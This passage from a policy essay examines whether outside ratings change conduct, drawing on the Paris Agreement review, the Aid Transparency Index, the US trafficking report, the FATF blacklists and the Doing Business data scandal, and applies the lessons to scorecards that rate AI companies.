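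The experiment leaves out much of what might make a review work in practice. The players were identified only by letters and had no voters, newspapers or later negotiations to worry about. Barrett and Dannenberg also mention difficulties that could make real reviews less effective. Countries' pledges use different measures, so it is hard to tell which countries are making similar sacrifices, and free riding usually gets worse as groups get larger. In a different laboratory game, pledging and reviewing did make groups more efficient, probably because cautious players could test whether their partners would cooperate before risking anything. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm, and they recommend combining it with other measures rather than abandoning it.

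### The Aid Transparency Index

Publish What You Fund, a small campaign group based in Britain, ranks aid donors by how much they disclose about their spending. It judges them against a voluntary standard, the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), and includes large donors whether or not they have adopted it. The 2020 edition covered 47 donors on 35 indicators (Weaver 2020, *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index*).

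The group has no money to give or withhold, so its index is a good test of whether a ranking can work without material pressure. Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, used data from 2006 to 2013 to compare donors' openness before and after the index first included them, and conducted more than 150 interviews. They concluded that the index influenced donors, mainly through the people who run aid agencies. Officials compared their agency with others, learned from the index what good disclosure looked like, and came to see openness as part of doing their job well.

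Pressure from professional peers is a more likely explanation than money, because donors do not depend on customers or lenders who might punish a low rank. But Honig and Weaver emphasise that donors' responses varied widely. China's Ministry of Commerce came last in several editions, and an official who does not regard the other agencies as peers has little reason to care about ranking below them.

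The study also can't fully separate the index's effect from other influences. Publish What You Fund did not choose donors at random, and donors were making promises about transparency in the same years, including a pledge to make all their aid transparent by 2015. Despite that pledge and the ranking, only ten of the 46 donors in the 2016 index, responsible for a quarter of all aid, met the benchmark, according to Devex's *Only 25 percent of aid meets transparency benchmark*.

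There is less evidence that publishing more data improved aid, as intended. Oxford Policy Management's *Evaluating aid transparency* found that few people used international aid data and even fewer used the data published under the IATI standard. People who used the IATI data did so more often to check other figures than to press donors to change. Even agencies in the index's top ten did not consistently inform people in the countries that received their aid. The AI transparency index could have the same problem if developers publish long reports that hardly anyone uses.

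### The US Trafficking in Persons report

The US State Department has published grades of other governments' efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. Governments do not apply to be graded. The first report covered 79 countries, and by about 2010 the report covered nearly every country. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3.

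Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, studied whether the report led countries to pass laws against trafficking. They counted only laws that banned all trafficking of men, women and children, whether for sex or labour, and set minimum sentences of about three to five years. When the reports began, fewer than 10% of countries had made trafficking a crime, and some years later about 70% had. Many might have done so anyway, because a United Nations agreement of 2000 required countries that ratified it to make trafficking a crime.

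The researchers therefore used the gradual expansion of the report. For each year from 2000 to 2011, they compared countries that were in the report with countries that were not, and estimated how likely each was to pass a full law if it did not already have one. They allowed for ratification of the UN agreement, civil liberties, the share of women in parliament and how many neighbouring countries had passed such laws. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to act in a given year. To see what this means, suppose an unreported country has a 3% chance of passing a law each year. Over five years its chance is about 14%. At 3.6 times the yearly chance, it rises to about 44%:

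1 − (1 − 0.108)^5 ≈ 0.44

The grade mattered too, as the next table shows.

| Grade in the previous year | Yearly likelihood of passing a law, compared with a country outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The large difference between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that governments react most when they fall below a line that everyone recognises as marking unacceptable conduct. A country's first fall below that line roughly doubled its yearly chance of passing a law, but only by the third year, so a scorer who checked after a few months would have missed most of the effect. Tier 1 countries also acted more often than countries not covered by the reports, perhaps to protect a good grade.

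Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department had simply graded countries that were about to act anyway. A country entered the report sooner if information about it was available and its trafficking problem was serious, but aid, trade and wealth made no difference. Governments with poor grades tended to be less democratic and more corrupt, which should have made them slower to pass a law. The main results held when the researchers left out the report's first four years or all European Union members.

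The comparison with unreported countries still has a weakness. Until 2009 the department included a country only if the department had evidence of more than about 100 trafficking cases there, and a country with few cases has less reason to pass a law. Kelley and Simmons found no link between the severity of trafficking and new laws, but the model with those measures violated one of its statistical assumptions, so they don't rely on its other results. The differences between tiers are more persuasive because every country in a tier was in the report.

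American money could be another explanation. Since 2004 a low grade has put a country's US aid at risk, though the US government has rarely imposed the penalty. Kelley and Simmons found that aid by itself had little effect on whether a country passed a law, and that being in the report mattered even for countries that received no US aid. They also found that countries did not get more aid after acting. Still, American power probably helped. After Honduras received a Tier 2 grade in 2004, a newspaper there urged the government to improve, both because it could lose American cooperation and because it had a legal and moral duty. Pakistan's Interior Ministry seemed more concerned with status. When the country came off the watch list, the ministry credited its minister and said the change had improved Pakistan's standing in the world.

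A law also frees no one unless police and courts enforce it. Kelley and Simmons chose laws as their measure because laws are fairly easy to verify, and they mention some research suggesting that strict enforcement reduces trafficking between countries. They call the tier system "hardly scientific". Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2011) object that the tiers measure compliance with an American statute and are too unreliable for some comparisons. The Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* calls for data on the number of victims and on whether anti-trafficking programmes work.

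Politics may also influence the grades. Malaysia fell to Tier 3 automatically in 2014, after four years on the watch list. The State Department raised its grade a year later, while the United States and Malaysia were negotiating a trade agreement, but denied that trade had influenced the decision. openDemocracy's *US troubling turn as global antitrafficking sheriff* argues more generally that alliances sometimes shape anti-trafficking efforts more than analysis of where those efforts would help most.

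### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its recommendations are not legally binding. It has about 40 members but also assesses non-members. It publishes a "blacklist" of the worst offenders and a "grey list" of countries with less serious failings, which can get off the list by carrying out an agreed plan.

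*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that the lists work because banks and investors respond to them. A bank that learns a country has weak controls may refuse its business or charge more, to avoid handling criminal money. The government then has a reason to change its laws even if it does not care what the FATF thinks. Morse expects this to happen when the organisation is a credible judge and the country is competing for capital. North Korea, which has spent years on the blacklist, competes little for capital. UCLA's *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2023), a summary of Morse's later book, says the FATF has enlisted the world's banks in its work.

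In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, then still a work in progress, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that, like some earlier findings, cast doubt on the idea that markets are responsible. They call the lists one of the least understood parts of the system, although most scholars and practitioners cite them to explain its influence.

The two positions can be reconciled. A government that fears losing foreign money may change its laws quickly enough to keep it, in which case a researcher would find no fall in investment. But officials could also respond out of embarrassment, as in the trafficking case, and a study of investment alone can't show which motive led to the change. Interviews with officials, or a comparison of countries that need foreign capital with those that don't, would be more informative.

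Regulation adds to the pressure from the market. The FATF calls on governments to make their banks take extra care with blacklisted countries and, in the most serious cases, to impose further restrictions. A bank that ignores this may get into trouble with its own regulator. The lists therefore combine publicity with legal duties, but those duties fall on banks in other countries, not on the government whose conduct the FATF wants to change.

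Blacklists are powerful but indiscriminate. A bank may find it cheaper to stop serving a poor country than to check each customer there, so honest exporters can lose the credit they need to trade. A government can also pass the recommended laws to get off a list and then do little to enforce them.

### Where the pressure comes from

The four schemes differ in whether a government can avoid judgement and in who has a reason to act on a bad result.

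| Scheme | Can a government avoid it? | Who can make a bad result costly |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Yes, by staying out or leaving | Voters and other governments |
| Aid Transparency Index | No, if it is a large donor | Officials at other aid agencies |
| Trafficking report | Hardly, since almost every country is in it | US officials, local campaigners and the press |
| FATF lists | No, because the lists include non-members | Banks, investors and the regulators who supervise banks |

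All four schemes rely partly on moral pressure, but only the trafficking report and the FATF lists can also threaten a country's income. The Aid Transparency Index suggests that a scheme can sometimes work without such a threat, although disclosing spending data is much easier for an agency than cutting emissions is for a country.

### Doing Business and the corruption of a ranking

Governments also have a reason to manipulate rankings that influence them. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments wanted a high rank to attract investors, and some set up special teams to improve theirs. They could raise their rank by changing only the rules the bank measured, which might do little for most businesses.

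The bank suspended the report in August 2020 after finding irregularities in its data, and ended it in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank hired to investigate, reported that bank staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders. Without the changes, China would have fallen from 78th place to 85th. At the time, the bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale also found improper changes to the 2020 edition that benefited Saudi Arabia, which was paying the bank for advice. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her role in the China case. She had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post.

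The bank had conflicts of interest, because it needed money from the governments it ranked and also sold them advice. Its senior leaders had enough access to the data to interfere. Many countries had similar scores, so small changes were enough to alter their ranks. The AI scorecards have some of the same weaknesses, such as Gray Swan's business ties to AI developers and the narrow margins between letter grades in the AI Safety Index. Nobody has shown that either scorer altered a result, but the temptation to do so will grow if customers or regulators start to rely on the scores.

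Publishing the underlying evidence would have made the changes to Doing Business harder to hide. Keeping fundraising and advisory staff away from the people who score would also help. Neither step would fully protect scorers from political pressure, and the trafficking grades are especially exposed to it because the State Department, which awards them, also conducts American diplomacy.

### What moved outsiders, and how companies differ

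The best evidence that a rating changed the conduct of governments that had promised nothing comes from the State Department's trafficking report. The department graded governments without asking them, and a clear line separated acceptable grades from shameful ones. A government with a bad grade could pass a specific law and expect credit for it the next year. The FATF lists share these features and add pressure from banks, though researchers disagree about how much that pressure matters. The Paris Agreement puts no pressure on countries that stay out, and Barrett and Dannenberg warn that emissions cuts benefit every country whether it contributes or not. They therefore suggest linking cooperation to benefits that outsiders can be denied, such as special trade arrangements or shared technology.

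Governments may also respond to one another without a grade. Kelley and Simmons found that countries, whether or not they were in the report, were more likely to pass a trafficking law when more of their neighbours had one. A country surrounded by neighbours with such laws was three to five times as likely to pass one in a given year as a country whose neighbours had none. Neighbours may have copied each other, but they may also have faced the same problem or the same campaigners, so this pattern is weaker evidence of influence than the effect of the grades.

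AI companies don't face some of the pressures that made governments responsive. A minister whose department gets a bad grade may have to answer to parliament and voters, while the head of a private company may answer mainly to himself and a few investors. A country can't easily do without foreign banks, but xAI could stop answering the AI Safety Index survey and keep selling its models. A company that delays a model may also lose customers within weeks, whereas passing a law against trafficking doesn't usually give rival countries an advantage.

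In other ways companies should be easier to influence than governments. A court can fine them or order them to change, large customers can demand proof of outside testing before they buy, and a few executives can change a policy without waiting for a parliament. If such customers were willing to buy elsewhere, they would put commercial pressure on a company outside a pledge, as banks do on a country on the FATF's lists. The company would then have a reason to improve even if it did not respect the scorer.
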